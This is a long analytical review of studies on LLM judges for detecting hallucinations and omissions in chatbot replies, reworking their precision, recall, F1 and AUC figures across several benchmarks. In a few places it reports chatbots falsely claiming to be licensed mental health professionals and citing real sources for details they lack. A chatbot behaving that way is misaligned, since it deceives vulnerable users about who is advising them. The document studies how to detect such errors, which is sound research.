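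They used the AUC to measure how well the scores separated complete from incomplete replies. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen incomplete reply gets a worse score than a randomly chosen complete one, so guessing gives 0.5. Unlike recall and F1, it doesn't depend on the threshold. On MedExpert, where 34% of replies were incomplete, the extra guidance changed recall a lot but the AUC very little.

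| Model and prompt | Recall | Precision | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, three-point scale | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3, three-point scale with examples | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| OpenBioLLM, three-point scale with examples | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 Mini, five-point rubric | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5 Mini, checklist | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

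Adding examples to the prompt raised the share of incomplete replies that Llama caught from none to half, mostly because it flagged more replies overall. GPT-5 Mini with the checklist caught every incomplete reply, but its precision equalled the prevalence of incomplete replies and its AUC was no better than guessing. o3's perfect recall on omissions followed the same pattern. No combination of model and prompt had an AUC above 0.56, and the model with biomedical training did no better than the others.

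Guidance can still help. On HealthBench, a larger set of medical conversations, examples raised Llama's AUC on the three-point scale from 0.53 to 0.63, although they lowered GPT-5 Mini's from 0.64 to 0.58. The labels may also be part of the problem, since Cecil and Freedman point out that only one person annotated most of MedExpert. But if judges missed omissions mainly because they lacked clinical guidance, detailed rubrics and clinicians' examples should have done more than shift the judges' threshold for flagging a response.

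Hallucinations may respond differently, because some take no clinical skill to recognise, such as a chatbot's claim to be a licensed professional. One extra sentence in the prompt could tell the judge to give a high score to any reply in which the chatbot claims to be human, however accurate the rest is. Hussain and colleagues tried automatic prompt optimisation and worked examples, with modest gains on the custom dataset and a larger one for GPT-5 on the Kaggle data. They don't report testing an instruction like this, or how many of the 87 hallucinations were false claims of this kind, so it's hard to tell whether the judge lacked clinical knowledge or just a clear statement of what the annotators were counting.

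## Attempts to improve the judge in the mental health study

Hussain and colleagues tried to improve the judge by adding worked examples to its prompt, optimising the prompt automatically, staging a debate between models and combining the votes of three models. On hallucinations, none of these methods reached an F1 of 0.667, the score that flagging every reply would get on a balanced sample. In their main proposal, an LLM answers many narrow questions about a reply, and a classifier trained on the answers decides whether to flag it. This method did better, with an F1 of 0.717 on the custom dataset and 0.849 on the Kaggle data.

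The researchers credit the narrow questions for the gain. On the custom dataset, though, most of it probably comes from the training, because a classifier trained on one model's direct answer and the length of the reply scored 0.727.

### Worked examples in the prompt

Hussain and colleagues added up to eight labelled examples to the judge's prompt. These are the F1 scores for hallucinations on balanced samples:

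| Judge | Dataset | No examples | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Custom | 0.043 | 0.147 | 0.147 | 0.109 | 0.129 |
| GPT-4o | Custom | 0.126 | 0.163 | 0.125 | 0.143 | 0.148 |
| GPT-4o | Kaggle | 0.093 | 0.186 | 0.221 | 0.282 | 0.290 |
| GPT-5 | Kaggle | 0.230 | 0.280 | 0.394 | 0.445 | 0.516 |

GPT-4o gives the clearest comparison because it judged both datasets. Eight examples tripled its F1 on the Kaggle data but barely changed it on the custom dataset. GPT-5 improved most, but the paper doesn't give recall for these runs. If GPT-5 raised no false alarms, its recall rose from 13% to 35%, and any false alarms would mean that both figures were higher. Without the actual recall, it is unclear whether GPT-5 became better at recognising hallucinations or just flagged more replies, as Llama mostly did in DeLucia and colleagues' experiments.

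The Kaggle labels may follow a pattern that a model can copy from examples but wouldn't infer from the definition. This is only a guess, though it would fit the doubts about where those labels came from.

GPT-4o-mini's score on the custom dataset rose from 0.043 to 0.147. This increase is smaller than the unexplained difference between its two runs without examples, which scored 0.043 and 0.169.

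GPT-5's steady improvement with more examples is somewhat unusual. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which tests whether LLM judges can stand in for human annotators, varied the number of examples on five datasets. Results mostly changed little beyond three to five examples, although two Gemini models kept improving up to fifteen on one dataset.

For omissions, GPT-5's F1 on the custom dataset rose from 0.678 to 0.700 with two examples but fell back to 0.677 with eight. On the Kaggle data, it fell slightly, from 0.609 to 0.593. GPT-4o scored higher than GPT-5 on that data, with 0.664 using six examples, but this is still no better than flagging everything.

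### Prompt optimisation, debate and voting

Hussain and colleagues optimised the judge's prompt automatically with MIPRO, which writes variants of a prompt, tests them and keeps the best. After 50 rounds, F1 had risen from 0.400 to 0.453. They conclude that prompt engineering alone can't match their classifier.

Optimisation raised the judge's AUC from 0.629 to 0.757, close to the 0.774 of the classifier with the highest F1 in the detailed results for the custom dataset. This suggests that the optimised judge ranked replies almost as well as the classifier, but it flagged too few of them, with 80% precision and 33% recall. A lower threshold might have closed much of the gap in F1. The samples also differed. The published scores imply that roughly 30% of the replies in the optimisation test contained hallucinations, but correcting for this would raise the judge's F1 only from 0.453 to about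 0.49.

In the debate, one LLM argued that a reply contained a hallucination, another defended the reply, and a third decided which was more convincing. The debate method scored 0.520, but 0.370 when the researchers added the feature scores described below. Flipping a coin would score 0.50 on a balanced sample.

For the vote, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each rated the replies on six criteria, including whether the chatbot was impersonating a therapist. This criterion is the closest thing in the study to a direct test for false claims of being a professional, but the paper doesn't report how well it worked on its own.

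The majority vote had an F1 of 0.370. A poor result was likely because when each judge misses most hallucinations, requiring a majority tends to miss even more. If three judges each catch 30% of hallucinations and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote catches only 22%. Flagging a reply when any one judge flags it would catch 66%, but with more false alarms. Hussain and colleagues also tried a cut-off of 0.3, which probably means that one vote in three was enough, and F1 rose to 0.556.

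Another problem is that judges can make the same mistakes, which Ren and colleagues blamed when combining judges didn't help. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on sets of language inference problems, with each problem labelled by 100 people. On one set, the models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. A majority vote of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy hardly helped.

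Yet in the mental health study, a classifier trained on the same three models' scores got an F1 of 0.729. It used their graded scores on all six questions rather than just three votes, and it could learn from the labels which scores were low enough to be suspicious. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, found a similar benefit on four benchmarks where judges compare answers. With labelled data for calibration, keeping all the judges worked better than keeping only the most accurate ones, and even a judge that is worse than chance can help if its bias is predictable.

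### Narrow questions and a trained classifier

The main proposal starts with the ordinary judge, which gives each reply a hallucination score and an omission score. An LLM then answers five more groups of questions.

| Dimension | What the LLM does |
|---|---|
| Logical consistency | lists 5 to 15 factual statements in the reply, then looks for contradictions between them |
| Entity verification | lists the named entities and the relationships between them, then rates how likely each is to be made up |
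| Factual accuracy | lists checkable claims, then rates each against established medical and psychological knowledge |
| Linguistic uncertainty | rates hedging, expressions of certainty and vague wording |
| Professional appropriateness | rates relevance, emotional tone, communication style and suitability for therapy |

Like the original judge, the LLM has no reference source for any of this.

The answers become 15 numbers, mostly ratings from 1 to 10. A conventional machine-learning classifier takes these numbers and the judge's two scores, and learns from the human labels how to weigh them. Hussain and colleagues trained separate classifiers for hallucinations and omissions. They used five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other four. They tried six LLMs to extract the features and eight types of classifier.

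The researchers argue that an LLM that can't recognise a hallucination can still answer these questions because, unlike a request for a direct verdict, they have an explicit standard. To rate hedging from 1 to 10, for example, the LLM can look for words such as "might" and "perhaps" in the text. The classifier then supplies the clinical judgment by learning which combinations of answers go with the experts' labels.

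This is plausible for hedging but less convincing for the claim checks and the rating of professional appropriateness, which seem to need the same knowledge as the original verdict.

Evidence from other tasks is mixed. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a judge that compares two answers to a writing request. When the judge graded every criterion before giving an overall verdict, its chance-corrected agreement with experts (kappa) rose from 0.49 to 0.79. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), researchers split rubrics into smaller criteria and clarified their wording without using human labels. The judges then agreed more with one another, but their agreement with people did not increase.

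Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, asked judges to pick the best of four answers and added one sentence on what to look for. Overall accuracy rose by three points, mostly on mathematics and safety. Accuracy did not clearly change on factual questions, where they told the judge to watch for false claims and hallucinations. Averaging eight scores from the same model helped more, raising accuracy from 71.7% to 81.5%, partly by breaking ties. The mental health study doesn't report trying averaging, though it might suit a judge that gives almost every reply a 1 or a 2.

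### The gains against simpler methods

All the scores below are for balanced samples.

| Task | Method | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Flag every reply | 0.50 | 0.667 |
| Hallucinations, custom | Text statistics, no LLM | 0.672 | 0.661 |
| Hallucinations, custom | One probability from Llama 3.3, plus reply length | 0.758 | 0.727 |
| Hallucinations, custom | Feature-based classifier | 0.751 | 0.717 |
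| Hallucinations, Kaggle | Feature-based classifier | 0.854 | 0.849 |
| Omissions, custom | Text statistics, no LLM | 0.532 | 0.532 |
| Omissions, custom | GPT-5 judge, two examples | not given | 0.700 |
| Omissions, custom | Feature-based classifier | 0.645 | 0.637 |
| Omissions, Kaggle | Feature-based classifier | 0.614 | 0.591 |

The classifier has some ability to tell good replies from bad, since its accuracy is well above 50% on every task. F1 understates this ability. By F1, the classifier is only slightly better than flagging every reply on the custom hallucinations, and worse on omissions in both datasets. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* proves that if a classifier's probabilities are accurate, F1 is highest when the threshold is half the best achievable F1. Here that would mean flagging any reply with more than about a one in three chance of an error, so a classifier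 with the usual 50% cut-off falls short of its best F1.

A fairer criticism of the feature-based classifier is that much simpler methods do nearly as well or better. One of these uses 29 text statistics, such as length and counts of hedging words and punctuation. On the 174 replies in the hallucination sample, the feature-based classifier got about 14 more right than the text statistics did.

Length can help identify hallucinations. In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), hallucinated answers to trivia and search questions tended to be longer than correct ones. Detecting hallucinations from the length of a single answer gave an AUC of 0.67 for one model and 0.69 for another, compared with 0.77 and 0.73 for semantic entropy, which compares the meanings of repeated answers. Length may also help in mental health, where Ni and colleagues found that the background part of a user's message was longer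 when the reply contained a hallucination (21.9 words on average, against 17.1 in matched cases).

The Llama result is the hardest to reconcile with the argument for narrow questions. The researchers asked for a direct verdict, which should fail if that argument is right, but a classifier trained on the verdict did as well as the 17 scores. For omissions, the GPT-5 judge, without any training, beat the feature-based classifier. In a separate comparison on the same 248 replies, GPT-5 as a plain judge scored between 0.670 and 0.700, and a classifier using features from GPT-5 scored between 0.600 and 0.663.

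The 0.717 figure may also be optimistic. The highest F1 in the detailed results is 0.707, and 0.717 otherwise appears only for a hybrid of the classifier with hand-written rules. Six LLMs and eight classifiers make 48 combinations, and choosing the best on the same small sample favours those that scored well by chance. The F1 of 0.707 had a standard deviation of 0.132 across the five folds of only about 35 replies each.

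The classifier's precision of 77% and accuracy of 75% are only possible together on a roughly balanced sample. They can't have been measured at the full dataset's hallucination rate of 1.97%, although Hussain and colleagues write that the classifier achieves its scores "under this realistic imbalance". The scores imply a false-positive rate of about 20%. On the full 4,418 replies, the classifier would catch about 59 of the 87 hallucinations and raise nearly 900 false alarms, for an F1 of about 0.11.

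### The ablations

An ablation test removed the judge's two scores from the classifier to measure how much they contributed. Without them, the classifier's F1 was 0.598 on custom hallucinations, or 84.8% of the full model's, and it kept 94.5% of the full model's F1 on omissions. Hussain and colleagues infer that the remaining features carry 80% to 95% of the signal. But the share of F1 retained is a poor measure of signal, because a rule that flags every response in a balanced sample would keep 95% of the full model's hallucination F1 while using no information about the responses.

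They also report that the entity fabrication score alone has a higher F1 than the judge's hallucination score (0.581 vs. 0.484). But the entity score's AUC is only 0.519, close to chance, while the judge's is 0.644, the highest of the five individual scores listed for that task. The entity score probably gets its higher F1 by flagging more replies.

Removing one input at a time also suggests that the judge's direct verdicts, which the researchers set out to replace, were among the most useful inputs. On the custom hallucinations, AUC fell from 0.708 to 0.585 without the judge's omission score and to 0.621 without its hallucination score. Removing any one narrow feature had a smaller effect, although with 174 replies some of these differences may be noise. On the Kaggle hallucinations, no single removal lowered AUC by more than 0.016.

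### Whether the classifier would work on new data

Each dataset had its own classifier, trained on that dataset's labels. No classifier was trained on one dataset and tested on the other, although the paper presents the Kaggle results as "cross-dataset validation". The paper also contrasts the judge's instability across datasets with the classifier's fairly steady F1 across six LLMs. Steady F1 across LLMs doesn't show that the classifier is stable across datasets, which is what an operator with a new chatbot needs.

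Trained detectors often lose accuracy on new data. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) compared a trained combination of judges with a fixed panel on how well they matched human rankings of summaries. The trained combination did better on one dataset held out of training, with a rank correlation of 0.70 against 0.64, but worse on another, with 0.63 against 0.68. In *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026), Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues detect medical hallucinations from a model's internal activity, and note that neurons selected to detect hallucinations in one domain transfer poorly to others.

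The classifier correctly flagged a reply that began "As a licensed mental health professional", with a probability of 0.79. The researchers attribute this to the reply's unusual mix of hedging and confident wording. Another chatbot also falsely claimed to be a professional when it told a distressed user to contact a friend, a relative or a "mental health professional (like me)". The classifier gave that reply a probability of 0.0005, apparently because hedging is normal in a sensitive reply. It had learned a style that often accompanies the error, so it could miss the same false claim from a chatbot that writes in a different style.

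### The comparison with human annotators

Hussain and colleagues describe their classifier as comparable to an individual human annotator. They recruited 233 people and kept 55 after removing those with an F1 below 0.2.

| Group | Annotators kept | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|
| General public | 15 | 0.667 |
| Patients with a mental health diagnosis | 17 | 0.623 |
| Care partners | 4 | 0.556 |
| Licensed mental health providers | 9 | 0.426 |
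| Mental health researchers | 9 | 0.406 |
| Administrators | 1 | not given |

The published average of 0.536 is the mean of the five group scores. Weighting each group by its number of annotators gives 0.56. The filter affects the average far more than the weighting does, because it removed three-quarters of the annotators for scoring badly. If the 178 excluded annotators averaged between 0 and 0.2, the mean for all 233 would be between about 0.13 and 0.28.

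Some exclusions were reasonable, since some annotators scored zero because their sample contained no errors. The filter should therefore have been based on what annotators were shown rather than their scores. The paper doesn't report how many of the 178 were shown errors and missed them.

Some people saw no errors at all, which also suggests that the replies they rated contained errors at roughly the natural rate, while the classifier's 0.717 comes from a balanced sample. Both numbers are inflated, for different reasons, so comparing them is little help in judging whether the classifier is as good as a person.

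Patients and care partners scored higher than clinicians, which the researchers attributed to direct experience of mental health problems. The general public scored highest, which doesn't fit that explanation. The scores are also very coarse because each person's sample contained so few errors. Someone with one error in their sample would get exactly 0.667 by catching it and raising one false alarm. The paper doesn't give the number of people excluded from each group, so the ranking may partly reflect whom the filter removed.

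## Hallucinations in real chat logs

The Kaggle results in the mental health study are hard to interpret because it is unclear who wrote or labelled the replies. AuthenHallu, a test set that Ren and colleagues released in October 2025, avoids both problems. Its 800 replies come from real conversations between people and chatbots, and human annotators labelled every one. The annotators found hallucinations in 31.4% of the replies. The best of six LLM judges had an F1 of 0.64, compared with 0.48 for flagging every reply.

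### From a million conversations to 800 replies

Ren and colleagues started from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chats from April to August 2023. They kept English dialogues with exactly two questions and two answers. They then removed duplicates and any dialogues with redacted names, content labeled unsafe by OpenAI's moderation, or questions shorter than 3 words or longer than 156. About 48,000 dialogues remained.

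Next they clustered the dialogues by the topic of the first question. They dropped the clusters about writing stories or code, because it is hard to judge objectively whether a story is wrong. That left about 25,600 dialogues on 24 topics. They selected 400 of these, taking more from the larger clusters and always choosing the dialogues closest to the centre of a cluster.

This makes the sample typical rather than random, so 31.4% does not estimate how often chatbots hallucinated in 2023. Unusual questions and long conversations are mostly missing. Many users also seem to have been testing the chatbots rather than relying on them, since the topics include greetings, jokes and "Chat & AI Equipment Tests". Vicuna-13B, a small open model, wrote the replies in 46% of the dialogues, while GPT-4 wrote them in only five dialogues.

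### The labels

Of the 251 hallucinations, 157 conflict with known facts. In one, a chatbot denied that an object falling from 100 metres lands with the same energy it gained when someone lifted it to that height. Another 85 conflict with the user's request, like the amphetamine reply described earlier. Only nine conflict with the context. In the published example, a chatbot working out the price of a bat and a ball contradicted itself within a single reply by writing an equation that didn't follow from the line before.

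Three annotators with computer science backgrounds labelled the first 200 dialogues independently, and a lead annotator settled disagreements. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.591, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. At this hallucination rate, that kappa implies that two annotators gave the same label to roughly 82% of replies. Scoring each annotator against each of the others gave an average F1 of 0.738. One person labelled the remaining 200 dialogues alone, so agreement on those labels can't be measured.

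### Six judges

Each prompt contained one question, its answer, and a one-sentence definition of hallucination as content that conflicts with the input, the model's own context or known facts. It contained no examples or sources. The judge had to answer only "Hallucination" or "No Hallucination". All six judges were open models from 2024 and 2025, and the number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters.

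The false-positive rates and balanced accuracies below follow from the published precision and recall.

| Judge | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.9% | 7.8% | 61.9% | 38.5% | 60.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 45.8% | 15.8% | 56.9% | 50.8% | 65.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.0% | 18.8% | 54.4% | 51.6% | 65.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 49.8% | 19.5% | 53.9% | 51.8% | 65.2% |
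| Qwen-3-32B | 64.5% | 17.1% | 63.3% | 63.9% | 73.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 72.1% | 28.2% | 53.9% | 61.7% | 71.9% |
| Flag every reply | 100% | 100% | 31.4% | 47.8% | 50.0% |

Mistral-7B's flags were right twice as often as random flags would be, but it would have had a higher F1 if it had flagged everything. Three other judges scored only three or four points higher than they would have by flagging everything. Larger models weren't reliably better. Llama-3.3-70B did no better than a model from the same family with about a ninth as many parameters.

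The annotators had an F1 of 0.738 against one another, which is a more realistic target for a judge than 1. Qwen-3-32B agreed with the final labels on 77% of replies, close to the 82% agreement between two annotators, but a judge that never flagged anything would have reached 69%. Ren and colleagues conclude that none of these judges is fit for medicine or law, which seems right given that even Gemma-3-27B missed 70 of the 251 hallucinations.

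The one-word answer may have held the judges back on arithmetic, where step-by-step reasoning helped GPT-4 in Zheng and colleagues' trials.

### Why voting didn't help

Ren and colleagues argue that correlated errors made voting ineffective, and their figures allow a rough check. A vote among Gemma-3-27B, Qwen-3-32B and Llama-3.1-8B caught 165 hallucinations and raised 110 false alarms. If the judges' errors had been independent, the vote would have caught about 170 and raised only about 63. The correlated errors therefore mostly added false alarms, because the judges tended to flag the same clean replies. Compared with Qwen-3-32B alone, the vote caught three more hallucinations but raised 16 more false alarms.

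Some of these shared false alarms may be real errors that the annotators missed, particularly in the half that only one person labelled.

A majority vote among five judges caught 145 hallucinations, 17 fewer than Qwen-3-32B alone, and raised slightly more false alarms. Three of the five had a recall below 50%. When Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3-32B both flagged an error, the vote still missed it unless at least one of these weaker judges flagged it too.

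### Showing the judge the earlier turn

In the test with dialogue history, the judges received the earlier turn only for the second answer in each dialogue, so every change in the next table comes from those 400 answers. The counts are again calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Judge | Caught, reply alone | Caught, with earlier turn | False alarms, reply alone | False alarms, with earlier turn |
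|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 70 | 73 | 43 | 74 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 115 | 105 | 87 | 77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 123 | 154 | 103 | 236 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 125 | 118 | 107 | 101 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 162 | 152 | 94 | 70 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 181 | 174 | 155 | 154 |

Showing the judges the earlier turn mainly changed how readily they flagged answers. Qwen-3-32B made ten fewer correct flags and 24 fewer false alarms, which raised its F1 slightly. A likely reason is that some follow-up questions make little sense alone. If a user asks "And in French?", a correct translation can look unrelated to the question when the judge can't see the earlier turn.

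Llama-3.1-8B caught 31 more hallucinations but raised 133 more false alarms. The model may have raised some of these by blaming the second answer for a mistake in the first, but that can't explain all of them. The 251 hallucinations fall in 163 dialogues, 88 with one in both answers and 75 with one in a single answer. At most 75 clean second answers can follow a hallucinated first answer, so at least 58 of the new false alarms must have come from dialogues with no labelled hallucination. Ren and colleagues suggest that the extra text introduced noise or confusion, which seems plausible for a model of this size.

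AuthenHallu has so few context conflicts that it hardly tests whether the conversation history helps a judge notice contradictions between turns. A judge can detect some of those conflicts, like the bat-and-ball example, without the history.

### How the mix of errors can change the scores

Hallucination rates in AuthenHallu vary widely by topic. They were 60% for maths and number problems and for questions about dates and times, 36% for medical questions, 14% for casual conversation and zero for jokes. These rates are rough because each topic has only about 17 dialogues on average.

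Topic alone could change F1 substantially. If Qwen-3-32B had the same recall and false-positive rate on every topic, its F1 would be 0.73 at the hallucination rate for maths and 0.48 at the rate for casual conversation. On maths, flagging everything would give a slightly higher F1 of 0.75.

Recall may also differ by topic, but Ren and colleagues don't report it by topic or error type. GPT-4's recall as a judge varied by topic on *DiaHalu* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024), an older dataset of expert-labelled dialogues between two copies of GPT-3.5 or two copies of GPT-4. GPT-4 caught 62% of the hallucinated dialogues about maths problems, 32% of those about factual questions, 31% of those about tasks such as finding a bus, and 21% of those that were chit-chat.

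These differences are large enough to change overall recall without any change in the judge. If 80% of the hallucinated dialogues were about maths and 20% were chit-chat, GPT-4's recall would be 53%. With the proportions reversed, it would be 29%.

Chen and colleagues argue that wrong facts and faulty sums are easier to spot than incoherence or irrelevance, which a judge can only detect by keeping track of the conversation. GPT-4's results support this for sums but not for facts, where its recall was about the same as on the task dialogues. Gemini 1.5 Pro did better on chit-chat (38%) than on factual questions (21%). The same mix of errors may therefore be easier for one judge than for another.

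The definition of hallucination also affects the mix of errors in a dataset. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) treats a wrong sum as faulty reasoning rather than hallucination. Under that rule, many of the errors in AuthenHallu's maths topic would no longer count, which might remove some of the errors that a judge like GPT-4 detects most easily.

### Simulated conversations and invented errors

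Before AuthenHallu, researchers usually built dialogue test sets by simulating conversations, as in DiaHalu, or by asking a model to invent errors, as in HaluEval. DiaHalu has 1,103 dialogues, and 43.2% of them contain a hallucination. GPT-4 detected 37.6% of these, and its F1 was 0.50. Asking it to reason step by step raised its F1 to 0.53, which is below the 0.60 that a judge would get by flagging every dialogue.

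These scores aren't directly comparable with AuthenHallu's, because each DiaHalu label covers a whole dialogue of six to ten rounds. Labelling the same AuthenHallu replies by dialogue would raise the prevalence of hallucinations from 31.4% to 40.8%, and the F1 of a detector that flags everything from 0.48 to 0.58. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, warn that researchers can compare scores directly only if the test sets have similar enough definitions, labelled units, metrics and examples.

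*HalluDial* (Luo, Shen et al., 2024) used both natural and invented errors, on a much larger scale. Five models wrote 91,785 replies, which GPT-4 labelled. GPT-4 also wrote 36,714 replies with invented errors, to which 18,357 clean ones were added from an existing dataset. On the mixed test set, GPT-4o had an F1 of 0.73 and GPT-3.5 had 0.54. Flagging every reply would score about 0.57, and Llama-2-7B scored 0.57 because it flagged nearly all of them. GPT-4o's balanced accuracy was 0.82 on the part with invented errors but 0.69 on the natural replies.

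The labels on the natural replies are open to doubt. GPT-4 wrote them using a correct reference answer and three worked examples. When Luo and colleagues used the same version of GPT-4 as a judge without those aids, its balanced accuracy against its own labels was only 0.66. A judge could therefore score low on this part of HalluDial because its judgments were wrong or because GPT-4's labels were wrong.

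### Newer judges and newer errors

No one appears to have published a re-run of AuthenHallu with 2026 models. The closest test on dialogues is in *Leveraging Low-Level Symbolic Competences for Unsupervised Grounding in Hallucination Detection* (Vukovic, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, on DiaHalu's 210 task dialogues.

| Method | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
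|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, from the original study | 31% | 6% | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, direct verdict | 97% | 93% | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with database | 57% | 22% | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Flag every dialogue | 100% | 100% | 0.53 | 0.50 |

The newer model scored clearly higher than GPT-4 on F1 and recall, but it flagged 198 of the 210 dialogues and could barely distinguish those with hallucinations from those without. The prompts may have differed, so the model may not be the cause of this result. Gemini did better when it first turned the dialogue into a database and then checked the replies against it.

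Vukovic and colleagues also built the database from a whole collection of dialogues and report that the extra context made the checks too strict. The evidence is very thin, since 42 of the method's 73 flags were correct with the larger database, compared with 43 of 73 with the smaller one.

Evidence on 2026 models comes from text other than real chat logs. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol on five types of error. The model's balanced accuracy ranged from 77% for contradictions within a text to 83% for conflicts with a source. On source conflicts, it missed only 5.9% of the errors but wrongly flagged 28.8% of the clean items. In one dataset, all six models in the study did 12 to 18 points better on fabricated facts than on contradicted ones, but in another there was no consistent gap. A difference between datasets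 can therefore easily look like a difference between error types.

*MedHalu* (Agarwal, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that LLMs were worse than medical experts, and sometimes worse than laypeople, at detecting hallucinations in answers to healthcare questions. The paper tested models including GPT-4, so these results may also be out of date.

The errors in chatbot replies have probably changed since 2023 too. Fan and colleagues gave newer models difficult questions about law, medicine, research and coding, with follow-up questions from a simulated user. Even with web search, Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, hallucinated in about 30% of cases. A typical failure was to cite a real source for details it didn't contain. A judge that sees only the question and the answer, as in AuthenHallu, would be unlikely to notice this. Fan and colleagues' judge searches the web and reads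 the cited sources. In a test covering only ten responses, it agreed with two human annotators on 87.9% of checks of whether a source supported a claim, while the annotators agreed with each other on 92.5%.

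## Planted errors and natural errors: the same detectors on four datasets

HalluDial's comparison of planted and natural errors relied on GPT-4's own labels for the natural ones. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues at Amazon and Carnegie Mellon (not the DiaHalu team) ran a better test in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026). They tried the same detectors on one dataset of planted errors and three of natural errors with human labels. Every detector had an F1 above 0.8 on the planted errors, but none reached 0.7 on the natural ones.

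They conclude that planted errors are easier to detect than natural ones. The evidence supports this for a detector trained on labelled examples, but it is much weaker for a plain LLM judge, because the datasets also differ in the share of replies that contain errors. On one of the natural datasets, that difference accounts for all of the judge's fall in F1.

### The four datasets

In all four datasets, the reply should be based on a supplied text, as in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a chatbot searches documents before it answers.

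*HaluEval* (2023) contains the planted errors. Li, Cheng and colleagues started from HotpotQA, a set of questions with known answers and supporting passages. They told ChatGPT to write an answer that "sounds plausible but is factually incorrect", using two different methods, and then to pick the more convincing result. One question asks for the political party of the man who opened the Royal Spa Centre in 1972. The right answer is "Conservative" and the planted one is "Labour Party". Each question has one right and one planted answer, so the prevalence of errors is 50%.

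For RAGTruth, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) gave six models everyday questions from MS MARCO, a collection of web searches, with three passages for each question. Two annotators marked the unsupported parts of every answer, and a third reviewed the answers on which they disagreed considerably. In one answer, the model wrote that 3D ultrasounds give the best pictures between weeks 20 and 32 of pregnancy, but the passage gave weeks 24 to 30.

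The third dataset, Dolly (NC), comes from *RefChecker* (Hu, Ru and colleagues, 2024). The name is misleading because these questions, too, come from MS MARCO, while the Dolly dataset was used for a different part of the benchmark. "NC" stands for "noisy context", because some of the retrieved text may be irrelevant. Seven models answered 100 hard questions selected from 1,000. To select them, Hu and colleagues had four models answer all 1,000, asked Falcon-40B, an early open model, which answers were hallucinated, and kept the questions with the most flagged answers.

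Chen and colleagues built TRIVIA+ from five existing question sets. They kept questions where a strong commercial model's answer shared almost no words with the reference answer, which raised the share of hallucinations. They then had two open models answer the same questions. Up to six annotators labelled each sentence, and a reply counts as a hallucination if any sentence is unsupported. In their example, a reply about the Battle of Gettysburg is a hallucination because it mentions more than 50,000 casualties, a number that isn't in the passage.

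| Dataset | Errors | Replies | Prevalence | Median length of supplied text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (questions) | planted | 20,000 | 50% | 321 characters |
| RAGTruth (questions) | natural | 5,934 | 29.1% | 1,200 |
| Dolly (NC) | natural, hard questions | 700 | 44.5% | 2,970 |
| TRIVIA+ | natural, filtered questions | 3,224 | 35% | 2,800 |

TRIVIA+ has by far the longest texts, with a mean of 9,300 characters and a maximum of 94,000.

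### The F1 scores

The judge was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. Chen and colleagues gave it the text, the question and the answer, and told it to think step by step and then give a yes-or-no verdict on whether the text alone supported every part of the answer. They also tried adding to the prompt three examples that the judge had got wrong, and rewriting the prompt with an automatic tool.

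They compared the judge with two other kinds of detector. The first, SelfCheckGPT, generates new answers to the question and flags a reply that is inconsistent with them. For the second, they fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a small open model, separately on each dataset's labels.

| Detector | HaluEval | RAGTruth | Dolly (NC) | TRIVIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain judge | 0.825 | 0.617 | 0.651 | 0.694 |
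| Judge with three examples | 0.828 | 0.628 | 0.646 | 0.692 |
| Judge with optimised prompt | 0.843 | 0.538 | 0.645 | 0.670 |
| SelfCheckGPT, using Claude | 0.869 | 0.346 | 0.667 | 0.675 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | 0.996 | 0.671 | not given | 0.663 |
| Flag every reply | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.52 |

The comparison is uneven because a detector with no skill would lose more than half its F1 by moving from HaluEval to RAGTruth, as the last row, calculated from the published scores, shows. SelfCheckGPT's F1 of 0.346 on RAGTruth is barely better than flagging everything.

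The RAGTruth figure in that row is based on a hallucination rate of about 18% in the test replies, inferred from the published precision, recall and accuracy. The 29.1% prevalence covers all the question-answering replies, not just the test set. Using it would raise the always-flag score to 0.45 and make the judge look weaker than it was.

### The judge without the effect of prevalence

The next table gives the plain judge's published precision and recall, along with error rates calculated from them.

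| Dataset | Errors in test data | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 50% | 0.783 | 0.872 | 24% | 0.82 |
| RAGTruth | 18% | 0.482 | 0.856 | 21% | 0.83 |
| Dolly (NC) | 43% | 0.646 | 0.655 | 27% | 0.69 |
| TRIVIA+ | 35% | 0.601 | 0.821 | 29% | 0.77 |

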